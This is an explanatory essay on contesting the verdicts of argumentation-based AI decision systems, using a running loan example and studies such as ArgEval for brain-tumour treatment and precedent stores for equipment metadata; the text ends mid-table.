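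Training a scorer to produce correct verdicts can also make its scores a less reliable measure of argument strength. Scores from prompting alone had a rank correlation of 0.878 with the expected order of arguments from strong to weak, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training one scorer to produce correct verdicts raised accuracy on one test set from 0.585 to 0.677, but reduced the correlation to 0.709. Also training it to rank arguments properly and to score paraphrases alike raised the correlation to 0.921, but accuracy fell back to 0.584. On a second test set, the two trained versions were about equally accurate. A user of the version trained only for correct verdicts might justifiably object that it scored a weak argument above a strong one, even though correcting such scores across many claims could make the verdicts less accurate.

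The evaluation rule also affects what a low score means. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) presents a system for reviewing data descriptions written by AI agents. Its illustrative rule gives an argument with no attackers or supporters a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. The system then adds up the strengths on each side and subtracts one total from the other. So if a reviewer lowered such an argument's base score to 0, it would still add 0.50 to its side, and the reviewer would have to remove it to stop it from counting.

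### Testing whether people's challenges help

All these accuracy figures were measured before anyone contested the verdicts, so they do not measure whether contestation improves the results. Suppose a system is right about 81 claims out of 100, and its users then correct 10 of the 19 wrong verdicts but overturn 15 of the right ones. The system is now right about 76 claims. Its guarantees still held, because every score the users changed moved the verdict in the direction they intended or left it unchanged.

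*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web application in which users can contest a verdict by moving a slider to change an argument's score, or by pressing a button to add an attacker or supporter. The program then revises its verdict. Users can choose between three evaluation rules, including DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, and can ask for up to four attackers and four supporters for each argument. The application limits generated graphs to two layers to avoid overloading users.

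Users can also type an objection into a chat window and let the application turn it into an attacker or supporter. This is convenient for someone who doesn't want to edit a graph, but it relies on a language model to interpret the objection before the calculation. If the model attaches the objection to the wrong argument, or records an attack as a support, the two properties guarantee only that the program will process the incorrect entry consistently. Users should therefore check how the model recorded their objection.

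Dejl and colleagues report no evaluation with users. Freedman and colleagues left human evaluation of ArgLLMs to future work, and the ITA paper still lists human-centred evaluation of contestability as future work in 2026. It suggests studying whether the explanations help people make decisions and whether the trained scores agree with human judgement. A direct test would also have to count how many correct and incorrect verdicts people overturn.

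The closest thing to such a test appears to be a case study in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), which examines how contesting one output affects the performance of a system called ArgEval. The system had made poor treatment recommendations in one medical case. For one option, radiotherapy at 60 gray, the graph contained four supporting and two attacking arguments. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting ones until the option's score fell just below 0.5. They also clarified the descriptions of two pieces of information about surgery. The system then extracted that information correctly, and the score for surgery dropped substantially.

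The two corrections are quite different kinds of challenge. Clarifying the unclear descriptions fixed a specific fault and improved the system's reading of the case. With radiotherapy, the researchers started from the recommendation they wanted and adjusted the scores until they got it. This shows that small edits can correct a known error, but it doesn't show that a patient or physician unsure of the right treatment would have found the same edits, or would have left a good recommendation alone.

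## Calculating which changes would give a desired verdict

Yin and colleagues automated the kind of backwards search that the ArgEval researchers used on the radiotherapy score. Their program takes an argument graph, a topic argument and a desired final strength, and looks for edge weights that would produce that strength. They call this task the contestability problem.

Their example is a film recommender. The topic argument is the film's overall rating, which "acting" and "themes" support and "writing" attacks. Tom Hanks and Meryl Streep each support "acting", while the theme of freedom supports "themes" and romance attacks it. The base scores reflect how good each of these is, perhaps according to reviews, and the edge weights represent how much a particular user cares about them. The system rates the film at about 0.83. The user thinks the rating should be 0.3, so the program has to find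 edge weights that would lower it to that value.

### What a weight changes

An edge weight multiplies the strength that passes along that edge. An attacker with a strength of 0.8, on an edge with a weight of 0.5, counts as an attacker with a strength of 0.4, and an edge with a weight of 0 has no effect. The evaluation rule then combines the weighted strengths as usual.

Every link in the loan graph has had a weight of 1 so far. Write w for the weight of the attack from "employment was not continuous" and v for the weight of the support from "income covers the repayments". Under DF-QuAD, the final strength of "grant the loan" is

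0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6v − 0.8w) = 0.5 + 0.3v − 0.4w.

If only the attack's weight can change, v stays at 1 and the formula becomes 0.8 − 0.4w. With w = 1, this gives the original refusal at 0.40. Reaching 0.6 requires w = 0.5, but the applicant only needs a weight below 0.75, because the bank lends at anything above 0.5.

Yin and colleagues give several reasons for changing weights instead of base scores or arguments. In the film graph, the base scores represent other people's reviews, which a user has no reason to change. If users could add or remove arguments, it would be unclear where new ones should come from or which to remove. Weights also allow finer corrections. In a graph for the film *The Town*, the argument "Ben Affleck" supports either "acting" or "writing" and attacks the other. A user who disagrees with his effect on the acting can change the weight of that link alone, whereas changing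 Affleck's base score would affect both.

The same feature helps with the borrower who changed employers for higher pay. Her job change supports both her income and the employment objection, but each of those two links has only one route onward to the topic argument. So strengthening the income link or weakening the objection link can never hurt her. With the job change scored at 0.5, "grant the loan" stood at 0.45. Reducing the objection link's weight to 0 raises this to exactly 0.50, which is still a refusal but moves in the direction she expected.

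### Which strengths are attainable

Some desired strengths are impossible whatever the weights. For graphs without loops, Yin and colleagues prove that two extreme settings give the limits:

- for the maximum, every support in the graph has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0;
- for the minimum, the topic's own attackers have a weight of 1 and its own supporters a weight of 0, while everywhere else supports have a weight of 1 and attacks 0, so that the attackers are as strong as possible.

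The topic's strength varies continuously with the weights, so it can also take any value between the two limits. This range always includes the topic's base score, which is its strength when all its incoming weights are 0.

In the loan graph, the maximum is 0.8 (v = 1 and w = 0) and the minimum is 0.1 (v = 0 and w = 1), so a target of 0.6 is possible but 0.9 is not. Suppose a cautious bank gave "grant the loan" a base score of 0.1 and "income covers the repayments" a score of 0.4. The maximum would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the bank would refuse the applicant under any weights. She would have to dispute a score or add an argument, and it would help her to know this before arguing about weights.

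The film example appears to fail this test. Yin and colleagues calculate that removing the link from "acting", which has the most influence, lowers the rating only from 0.827 to 0.802. The other two direct links are even weaker. Based on the published figures, removing the support from "themes" and giving the attack from "writing" its full weight would lower the rating to about 0.78 at the lowest. A user who wants 0.3 can't get it by changing weights, because the film's base score is high and reweighting hardly changes the rating. The paper does not give a set of weights that would produce 0.3.

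### Following the gradient

To decide which weights to change, the program measures how sensitive the topic argument's final strength is to each one. This sensitivity is a gradient, the change in strength divided by a very small change in the weight. Yin and colleagues call these values gradient-based relation attribution explanations.

In the loan graph, the gradient is −0.4 for the attack and +0.3 for the support. Lowering the attack's weight by 0.1 therefore raises the final strength by 0.04. In the film graph, the gradient is about 0.024 for the link from "acting", 0.017 for "themes" and −0.003 for "writing". The four links lower down have gradients smaller than 0.0014 in size. Of these, the link from "romance" has a negative gradient because "romance" attacks something that supports the film.

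A gradient describes only the current graph. Once the loan graph includes the rebuttal about required training, the employment objection has a strength of 0.24 and the gradient of its attack shrinks from −0.4 to −0.12. The gradient's sign is more dependable than its size. The 2026 paper extends the guarantee about the sign, which covered links with a single route to the topic, to links with several routes, as long as they all help the topic or all harm it.

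The program uses these gradients in a loop:

1. It computes the topic's strength and stops if this is within 0.01 of the target.
2. It adds 0.00001 to one weight, recomputes the topic's strength, records the effect and restores the weight. It does this for every link.
3. It moves every weight in the direction that brings the topic closer to the target, by an amount proportional to the gradient. A weight that would go below 0 or above 1 stops at the limit.
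4. It returns to the first step, for up to 1,000 rounds.

With a target of 0.6 and a fixed step size of 0.25, the loan graph takes five rounds.

| Round | Weight of the attack | Weight of the support | Final strength of "grant the loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

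The program would also raise the support's weight, but that weight is already at its limit. The verdict changes in the third round, and the last two rounds only bring the score closer to the requested number.

Weights of 0.2 for the attack and 0.6 for the support also give exactly 0.60. Under those weights the bank would care less about income and hardly at all about career breaks, which is a very different lending policy. Either set of weights solves the contestability problem. Yin and colleagues suggest user studies to learn which kinds of solution people find most intuitive or acceptable.

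### Tests on synthetic graphs

Yin and colleagues tested the program on two kinds of randomly generated graph. The first kind imitates recommender systems and had between 10 and 100 arguments and about as many links, with 100 graphs of each size. The base scores and weights were random, and each link was equally likely to be an attack or a support. The second kind imitates small neural networks, with arguments in layers and links only between neighbouring layers. The largest had 65 arguments and 904 links.

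| | Recommender-like graphs | Network-like graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation rules | DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third rule | One rule based on neural networks |
| Targets reached | 100% | 100% |
| Most attempts needed for any graph | 4 | 2 |
| Longest average running time for any setting | Under 1.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Longest median running time for any setting | Under 0.12 seconds | 6.44 seconds |

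An extra attempt means the program failed to reach the target in 1,000 rounds and started again from different weights. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer, so the program should be fast enough for a graph the size of a loan decision.

The perfect success rate is less impressive than it looks because the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so it was never impossible or close to a limit. In some of the recommender-like graphs, the target was also met before the program changed anything. Yin and colleagues note that the topic argument might have few or no arguments leading to it. Given how they generated the links, it would have none in about one graph in seven. Its only attainable strength is then its base score, which is therefore also the target.

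The tests show that the program quickly finds suitable numbers when they exist. The tests involved no users or real decisions, and the weights in them had no correct values. Yin and colleagues listed real applications and user studies as future work in the 2025 version of the paper, and they still call for user studies in the 2026 version.

### Changing base scores instead

Two related methods look for new base scores while keeping the links and their weights unchanged. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) produce counterfactual explanations for argument graphs by finding base scores that would give a topic argument a desired final strength, or bring it past a threshold. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a strength change explanation as a set of new base scores that puts two or more arguments in a desired order of final strength.

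Kampik and colleagues also use a credit application as an example. One argument stands for acceptance and another for rejection, and the lender accepts the application only if the first ends up stronger. The explanation shows which base scores would reverse the two arguments' order of strength. Whoever requests the explanation must first specify which arguments' base scores may change, and the others stay fixed.

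The newer method includes the older one as a special case. One can give the topic argument a final strength of exactly 0.6 by adding a dummy argument with a base score of 0.6 and no links, and requiring both arguments to have the same final strength.

The methods give several ways to get from 0.40 to 0.60 in the loan graph. Each row shows a change to one number, with all the others held fixed.

| Number that changes | From | To | What the change would mean |
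|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the attack from "employment was not continuous" | 1.0 | 0.5 | The objection matters half as much to lending |
| Base score of "employment was not continuous" | 0.8 | 0.4 | The objection itself is weaker |
| Base score of "income covers the repayments" | 0.6 | 1.0 | Her income covers the repayments beyond doubt |
| Base score of "grant the loan" | 0.5 | 0.75 | The bank starts out in favour of lending |

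The first two rows have the same effect on the verdict, since 0.5 × 0.8 and 1 × 0.4 are both 0.4, but they represent different ways to challenge the decision. Yin and colleagues describe a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. An applicant could therefore dispute the score by questioning how well founded the objection is, or accept the objection completely but dispute its weight, saying it has little to do with repaying a loan.

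Kampik and colleagues want explanations to change as little as necessary, and they measure a change by adding up the differences in base scores. In the loan graph, the last row of the table has the smallest change, at 0.25, while either of the other two scores would have to change by 0.4. The "optimal" explanation is therefore that the bank should have been more willing to lend. This is the least useful suggestion in the table, because it would apply equally to anyone the bank refused. Keeping the topic argument's score fixed would rule out this explanation.

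Kampik and colleagues' experiments show that this exclusion makes the search harder. They used layered graphs with three or eight arguments in the final layer, and had their program try to put those arguments in a given order. They tested 100 random graphs for each of four graph structures.

| Arguments whose base scores may change | Share of graphs solved, by structure |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 0% to 3% |
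| Layers between the first and the last | 24% to 87% |
| All arguments | 99% to 100% |

When every score can change, there is always a trivial solution, which is to put the base scores of the final arguments in the desired order and set every other base score to 0. This in effect sets the verdict by hand and discards the reasons for it. The program almost never found a solution when it could change only the first layer, which might represent facts about an applicant. The results don't show whether no solution existed or the search missed it. A loan decision would be easier than most of these tests because it needs only two arguments in the right order.

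The successful solutions changed the base scores a lot. When the program could change only the layers in between, the average change was 0.08 to 0.39 per argument, depending on the structure. The search stops at the first set of scores that gives the right order, without looking for the smallest change. An applicant who received such an explanation might have to justify dozens of new scores at once.

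### Why a desired result is not a ground

All of these methods start from the answer somebody wants. This is reasonable for the film recommender, because the weights are supposed to describe the user's tastes and she is the best authority on those. If she says she cares less about acting than the system assumes, that is enough reason to change the weight. The recommendation is for her alone, so if she is mistaken, she wastes an evening on a bad film.

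The loan applicant is in a different position. The weight on career breaks is part of the bank's lending policy, and her wanting a loan is no evidence that the policy is wrong, since nearly every refused applicant wants one. Suppose two applicants have identical graphs, but one took her break for required training and the other was out of work and is likely to default. Given a target of 0.6, the program returns a weight of 0.5 for both, because nothing in its input distinguishes the mistaken refusal from the sound one.

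Leofante and colleagues expect a contester to give grounds, but the contestability problem includes only the number the contester wants. Yin and colleagues say openly that they aim to align decisions with subjective user preferences. Their 2025 version also gave model errors as a possible cause of unwanted outputs, but the corresponding passage in the 2026 version mentions only a mismatch with preferences. "Personalisation" would be a more accurate name for what the method does in the film example. Applied to loans, the method computes what would have to change for the applicant to be approved. That is closer to the counterfactuals used for recourse, except that it changes the bank's reasoning instead of the applicant's circumstances.

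The calculated weight can also misrepresent the applicant's complaint. Her rebuttal about training raises "grant the loan" to 0.68. Without the rebuttal, an attack weight of 0.3 gives the same figure. But that weight would mean that career breaks matter little to the bank, when her point was that her employer required this one. The program can only adjust links already in the graph, so it cannot detect a missing argument.

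But the bank's original weights may have no better basis. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, for example, describes a scoring system that gives every link a weight of 0.3, which the paper presents as illustrative and not fitted to outcomes. The weights in the loan graph are 1 only because nobody set them to anything else. An applicant can fairly ask the bank why career breaks have the weight they do. If the bank has no answer, its refusal is poorly supported, but that would not make 0.5 the correct weight.

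### Using the calculation to find the dispute

The best defence of these methods is that they show a person where to direct her argument, and she can then supply the grounds herself. Suppose the bank accepts the employer's letter and scores the rebuttal at 0.7, but gives the rebuttal's attack on the employment objection a weight of only 0.3, because it considers the reason for a break to have little bearing on whether employment was continuous. The objection then has a strength of 0.632 and "grant the loan" has a strength of 0.484, so the bank still refuses.

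| Link | Current weight | Gradient | Weight needed for a loan, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment objection attacks the loan | 1.0 | −0.316 | Below about 0.95 |
| Income supports the loan | 1.0 | +0.300 | Cannot rise any further |
| Training rebuttal attacks the employment objection | 0.3 | +0.280 | Above about 0.36 |

The calculation shows the applicant that more proof of her income's importance would be wasted effort, and that a small change to either of the other two weights would be enough. She probably lacks the default statistics she would need to challenge the first weight, but she might have evidence about the third. If her contract shows that she stayed on the payroll throughout the course, the reason for her break bears directly on whether her employment was continuous. She should therefore argue about the third link, where her contract gives the bank a reason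 to change its mind, even though the first link has the largest gradient.

This works less well on large graphs. In a network-like graph with 904 links, the program may adjust hundreds of weights slightly, in which case no single link decides the dispute. The most influential link may also be sound, while the mistake is in a base score that the program does not change.

The order of the steps also matters. If the applicant first says what she disputes and why, the bank can let the program change only the numbers that her evidence concerns. Kampik and colleagues' method already allows this for base scores, because the user chooses which arguments may change. If her evidence concerned only the career break, the objection's strength would have to fall below 0.6 for her to get the loan. An assessor would then judge the objection's strength from the evidence, preferably before seeing that figure,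 because an assessor who knows that 0.59 means a loan and 0.61 means a refusal may decide on the verdict first and choose a score to match.

Yin and colleagues warn that someone could also use their method to steer outcomes covertly, and they recommend ways to track and expose changes to the weights. For instance, the applicant's score is 0.68 with the training rebuttal at full weight. A bank that wanted to refuse her anyway could set a target score just under 0.5 and find that reducing the rebuttal's weight to 0.35 gives 0.498. It could then truthfully tell her that it had accepted her letter and had not changed any base scores. To detect this, she or a regulator would need a record of each weight before and after the change, who changed it, and the reason they gave at the time.

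## Making a successful challenge count in later cases

Once the bank accepts the applicant's rebuttal about required training, her score rises to 0.68 and she gets her loan. But if the bank changes only her graph, the next applicant with the same history will start from 0.40 and have to make the same argument. ArgLLMs have this weakness because the language model generates a new graph for each claim, so correcting one graph has no effect on the next.

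Two systems from 2026 are designed to carry corrections over to later cases. ArgEval lets users edit arguments that many cases share. The other system, which checks descriptions of industrial data, would store corrected decisions for programs to use in similar cases. Either approach could save people from having to challenge the same error repeatedly, but it could also spread one person's mistake to later cases.

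### One argument graph for many patients

Adam Dejl, Matthew Williams and Francesca Toni present ArgEval in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. They use it to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines in advance and prepares a general argument graph for each treatment, in three steps:

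1. It lists the treatments that the guidelines mention. Four guidelines produced 179 entries, of which the researchers kept nine common ones.
2. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against recommending it, and gives each argument a base score.
3. It attaches a condition to each argument, specifying which patients the argument applies to.

When a new patient arrives, the model reads the case description and extracts the facts needed to check the conditions, such as the patient's age. An ordinary program then deletes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, together with any arguments that depend on it, and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

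One of the test patients is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which rates how well patients cope with daily life, is 90 out of 100. The graph for surgical removal of the tumour contains four arguments.

| Argument about surgery | Base score | Condition | Applies to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports: complete removal goes with longer survival | 0.80 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score of 70 to 100 | No |
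| Supports: surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.80 | Grade 4 tumour, safe removal possible | No |
| Attacks: doctors should take a biopsy where removal is not safe | 0.88 | Tumour involves a critical brain structure, or Karnofsky score of 49 or less | Yes |
| Attacks: trials in elderly patients found no survival advantage over biopsy | 0.70 | Grade 4 tumour, age 65 or over | Yes |

Surgeons cannot safely remove a tumour from the thalamus, so neither supporting argument applies. The two attacking arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964. The topic argument starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02, so ArgEval does not recommend surgery.

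Users can correct a fact about a particular patient, such as age, which is a local contestation. They can also change an argument, a base score, the list of treatments or the definition of a fact, which is a global contestation because later patients' results depend on these too.

### How far an edit reaches

The loan graph could work in the same way. "Employment was not continuous" would apply to anyone who had taken a career break, and "income covers the repayments" to anyone with a high enough income. Suppose the bank agrees with the applicant whose employer required her training, and wants to make the correction permanent. It could add her rebuttal to the shared graph, applying only when an employer required the break. Or it could lower the base score of the employment objection from 0.8 to 0.5. The two changes would affect four applicants as follows.

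| Applicant | Before | Conditional rebuttal added | Objection lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break for required training, sufficient income | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Break spent out of work, sufficient income | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| No break, sufficient income | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Break for required training, insufficient income | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Both edits give the original applicant her loan. Adding the rebuttal changes no other verdict in the table, but lowering the score also gets the borrower who was out of work approved, even though nobody argued that his refusal was wrong. The choice between the edits hardly matters if only she uses the graph, but in a shared graph it determines which lending policy applies to other applicants.

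The bank's program can apply the exception correctly only if the bank has recorded why people took career breaks. ArgEval writes its conditions in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data. Under the ordinary rules of that format, a condition like the one printed in the paper counts as met if the relevant fact is missing. A bank that wrote its condition the same way, without making the reason for the break a required field, would excuse every career break with no recorded reason.

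Dejl, Williams and Toni define a method as globally contestable if contesting its reasoning in one case can lead to a version that performs better on other cases, according to a measure chosen beforehand. Improvement need only be possible, so a method can meet the definition and still get worse after a particular edit. Whether the bank's edit is an improvement depends on how many of the newly approved borrowers repay their loans.

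### Testing ArgEval

The researchers tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients. They combined four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three values of a tumour marker and two sexes, and had a language model turn each combination into a short description. They included sex as a distraction because it should not normally affect treatment. An oncologist advised on and reviewed the rules that labelled each of the nine treatments "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended" for each patient, giving 3,240 labels.

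A score counted as a match if it fell within the band for the correct label:

- 0.5 to 1 for "recommended";
- 0.25 to 0.75 for "maybe recommended";
- 0 to 0.5 for "not recommended".

The bands overlap to allow for uncertainty in medical decisions, but this makes the test rather lenient. Each band covers half the scale, so random scores would match about half the labels. If the bands include their endpoints, a system that scored every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label without recommending anything. The researchers guard against this by also measuring how well each system ranks the treatments.

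The test used two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, and compared ArgEval with plain questioning and with ArgLLMs adapted to choose between treatments.

| Method | Share of labels matched |
|---|---|
| Plain questioning, gpt-oss-20b | 0.88 |
| Plain questioning, Qwen3-30B | 0.86 |
| Adapted ArgLLMs, eight variants | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| ArgEval with the topic argument fixed at 0.5, eight variants | 0.69 to 0.88 |
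| ArgEval with the topic argument scored by the model, eight variants | 0.44 to 0.77 |

The best version of ArgEval is therefore about as accurate as asking a language model directly, and the worst does worse than random scoring. The researchers suggest that letting the model score the topic argument works badly because a treatment can be good in general but wrong for a particular patient. They attribute the wide variation between versions to the shared graphs, since any flaw in a graph affects every later patient, just as a correction does.

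Sharing the graphs saves computation because, once they exist, the model only has to extract facts from each patient's description. Even counting the text for building the graphs, every version of ArgEval generated less than half as much text as either of the two plain models.

The test is also limited because its correct labels came from explicit rules about a few facts, which probably suits a system that works by checking conditions. A system could match those rules without choosing the treatment that would help a real patient most.

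### What happened when the researchers contested one case

The 85-year-old man is the patient in the case study described earlier, in which the researchers themselves contested ArgEval's recommendations. They deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with middling accuracy. It had correctly ranked radiotherapy at 40 gray (a unit of radiation dose) first, but had ranked two unsuitable treatments, radiotherapy at 60 gray and surgery, above the drug temozolomide.

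The arguments against 60 gray were based on the correct claim that the lower dose usually suits elderly patients better, while those for it were based on the patient's good general condition. The researchers changed all six base scores.

| 60 gray | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base scores of the four supporters | 0.93, 0.92, 0.88, 0.87 | 0.75 each |
| Base scores of the two attackers | 0.85, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.90 |
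| Combined support | 0.9999 | 0.9961 |
| Combined attack | 0.9700 | 0.9970 |
| Final strength of the treatment | 0.515 | 0.4995 |

The paper calls these adjustments small, though one supporter's score fell by 0.18. They had to be fairly large because, under DF-QuAD, four strong supporters bring the combined support so close to its maximum that small reductions barely change it. For the same reason, the score for 60 gray would fall only from almost 1 to 0.998 for a younger patient to whom all four supporters and neither attacker applied.

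The problem with surgery had a different cause. The graph already contained suitable arguments against it, but the model had failed to apply them to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers rewrote the definitions of two facts, whether safe removal is possible and whether the tumour involves a critical structure, to mention the thalamus. The score for surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02, although no argument or base score in its graph had changed.

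After these edits, all nine of the patient's scores matched their labels, up from seven. Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a gain of about 251 labels out of 3,240. This put the corrected version only about three labels ahead of plain questioning of the same model, which had a match rate of 0.8775.

This is good evidence that one contestation can improve many later recommendations. The size of the gain is less informative, because a third of the test patients had tumours in the thalamus, which the new definitions mention. A hospital with few such patients would gain less from that edit. The paper does not report how much each edit contributed or how many labels stopped matching. The researchers contested only one case, so it is unclear how often a correction that helps one patient would harm others.

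### Learned rules that gain exceptions

In ArgEval, the user has to decide which part of the shared graph to change. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025), a program works out the change from the result the user wants. The program learns rules from examples of correct decisions, and each rule can have exceptions.

In one illustration, a bank uses a program to decide who gets a loan. Claudia, Bob and Jo all have jobs, and Bob and Jo have been on leave. The bank gives the program two examples, that Claudia should get a loan and Bob should not. The program learns that people with jobs get loans unless they have had a career break, and that leave counts as a break. It therefore refuses Jo, who was on maternity leave. When someone contests the refusal, the program adds an exception for maternity leave. It now approves Jo, and will approve later applicants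 in her position, but still refuses Bob.

The program must fit the new example without changing the outcome of any earlier one. This prevents a correction for one person from silently reversing decisions the bank has already approved. But it also preserves any mistakes among the earlier examples. If Bob had taken parental leave and the bank had wrongly used his refusal as an example, he could not contest it under this method. De Angelis and colleagues leave contradictions between new and old examples to future work.

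The program works out the reason for the result that the person contesting the decision asks for. There were so few facts about Jo that maternity leave was the obvious exception. A real applicant's file might contain dozens of facts, such as her postcode, that distinguish her from people the bank refused, and an exception based on any of them could fit the examples. Someone should therefore read a new rule before the bank uses it.

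De Angelis and colleagues tested the method on six standard datasets, adding ten examples to each, one at a time. Updating the rules was always faster than relearning them. For the largest dataset, relearning took about eight to ten minutes and an update took less than 12 seconds. The new examples came from the datasets, not from people with complaints. The comparison covers speed and the number of rules, but not accuracy on new cases.

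### Storing a corrected decision as a precedent

A correction can also last without changing a general rule. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Humza Akhtar and Brian Freeman propose storing corrected decisions as precedents. Their system deals with metadata, or data that describes other data, such as a label identifying what a sensor measures. Their examples come from heating and air-conditioning equipment. If a sensor's label is wrong, monitoring software may diagnose a fault that doesn't exist, and engineers may copy the label to every unit of the same model.

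In the proposed workflow, AI agents suggest the metadata and a data steward, an employee who knows the equipment, reviews it:

1. An analyser collects the relevant records and documents, and looks up similar past decisions.
2. Several agents write arguments for and against each possible answer, citing a source and giving a base score for each argument.
3. The steward accepts, rejects, modifies or adds arguments, and the program recalculates the scores after each change.
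4. The program selects the answer with the highest score and stores the decision with its evidence and arguments.

In an invented warranty case, an air-conditioning unit has a fault code that points to a temperature sensor. The possible causes are a faulty sensor and a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls airflow. One argument for blaming the sensor cites a service bulletin, but the bulletin covers only units with serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this one ends in 2407. The steward rejects that argument and adds one against blaming the sensor, because a technician had already replaced it without fixing the fault.

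Each answer's score is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. The linkage scores 0.839 throughout. The paper gives no scores for the steps in the second and third rows below, so these were calculated with its formula.

| Change to the arguments about the sensor | Score for "faulty sensor" | Selected cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | Faulty sensor |
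| Lower the bulletin argument's base score from 0.80 to 0 | about 0.65 | Loose linkage |
| Reject the bulletin argument | about −0.04 | Loose linkage |
| Reject it and add the argument about the replacement | −1.016 | Loose linkage |

This formula gives an isolated argument a strength of at least 0.50, so giving an argument a base score of 0 has much less effect than rejecting it. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that an argument's presence can matter more than a modest change in its base score. In the software they built, any argument a steward adds also starts with a base score of 0.85, whether it cites a technician's note or a vague recollection.

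They acknowledge other limits of the example. They invented the base scores to illustrate the method, and the results do not measure accuracy. Two of the arguments for the faulty sensor come from the same warranty claim, so the formula may count one piece of evidence twice.

The record is the part of the proposal most useful for contestation. It would contain the evidence available at the time, every argument with its source, its score and the version of the model that wrote it, and the results before and after review. It would also list the steward's actions in order, each with a name and a reason. Rejected arguments would stay in the record. An auditor could recompute the decision from the stored arguments without running the language model again.

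A verified decision could enter a library that the analyser searches when a similar case comes up. The working software does not yet add its decisions to the library. It uses invented data and runs the full process on only one sensor. It also overwrites an argument if someone edits it a second time, so it does not keep the complete history that the proposal requires.

### Rules and precedents spread corrections differently

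The argument's condition determines which patients an edit to ArgEval's shared graph affects. It is less certain which later cases a precedent will affect, because the search has to find it and an agent then has to decide whether it is relevant. The steward's correction may therefore have no effect on a later case that it should have settled, or may influence one that only looks similar.

In Akhtar and Freeman's other example, "DISCH-T" refers to the temperature of mixed air on one manufacturer's air handlers, but to the temperature of the air supplied to the room on another type of unit in the same product series. A search by name alone could retrieve the wrong precedent, so the record has to include the type of equipment.

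The bank would face the same choice. A precedent that reads "approved despite a career break" might help borrowers whose breaks had nothing to do with training. A written condition avoids this, but someone has to decide in advance whether it covers training that the employer only encouraged. With a precedent, the bank can leave that question open until such a borrower applies, which may be sensible when it has seen only one case.

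### Approving, testing and undoing a lasting change

A lasting correction applies to people who had no part in the dispute. The steward who corrects a label may be wrong, and contributors may try to change a shared graph to favour themselves. The operator therefore needs a way to approve, test and reverse changes.

ArgEval lets users edit the shared graphs but has no procedure for approving their edits. Akhtar and Freeman propose a "promotion gate" that would admit only verified decisions to the library and record who promoted each one. In their sample record, the same steward rejects one argument, adds another and authorises the result. That may be enough for a decision about one faulty air-conditioning unit, but for a change to a lending policy, a second person should check the reasons and the conditions and have the authority to refuse the change.

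Testing can take little work if the operator has kept the facts of past cases. The bank could run its old applications through the edited graph and list every verdict that changes. It would then see that weakening the employment objection also approves people who were out of work. It could not tell whether those approvals are right, because nobody knows whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The ArgEval study could measure improvement only because its data included a label for every patient and treatment.

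Later edits can also undo a correction by accident. The corrected score for 60 gray was only 0.0005 below the threshold. If another user raised one of the four supporters from 0.75 to 0.85, the score would rise to 0.5003, putting the unsuitable treatment back above the threshold. To prevent this, the operator can save each successful contestation as a test that every later version has to pass, much as De Angelis and colleagues' program keeps its earlier examples correct. The operator should also have a way to retire a test that turns out to be wrong.

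Restoring the old score does not fully reverse a change, because some decisions will have relied on the change while it was in force. Under Akhtar and Freeman's proposal, a reviewer could demote a precedent, and the system would flag the decisions that had used it. The steward could then correct those labels. But a bank that withdrew a mistaken exception could not fairly take back the loans it had already made, and a hospital cannot reverse a course of radiotherapy. A change should therefore be checked more carefully before anyone relies on it when the resulting decisions would be harder to reverse.

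In both systems, the person who contests the decision is a professional. ArgEval is intended for clinicians, and the metadata system relies on stewards who know the equipment. The patient has no role in ArgEval, and the owner of the air-conditioning unit has no role in the metadata system's warranty case. This is partly reasonable, since a patient who knows that a treatment is wrong for him may not know how the shared graph should change for everyone else.

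The loan applicant is in a similar position. She can prove that her employer required the training, but she does not know how the bank should treat other career breaks. The bank could correct the decision on her loan immediately and have its staff consider a general exception separately, so that she doesn't have to wait for a change in policy. It would also need a rule that somebody must consider the exception and give reasons for the outcome. Without that rule, it could repeat what happened in Australia's robodebt scheme, where successful individual appeals left the system unchanged.

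## Which requirements correspond to changes in an argument graph

The bank cannot require staff to consider exceptions by editing the loan graph, because such a rule has to bind people. Many other requirements do correspond to an operation that a person can perform in a graph. The table below pairs the main legal duties and design requirements with the closest operation, on three generous assumptions: the graph itself makes the decision, it is small and in plain words, and the applicant can see all of it. A match is full if the operation alone satisfies the requirement, partial if somebody has to do the rest, and absent if no operation would help.

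| Requirement | Operation on the graph | Match | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the decision | Show the graph | Full | Nothing more |
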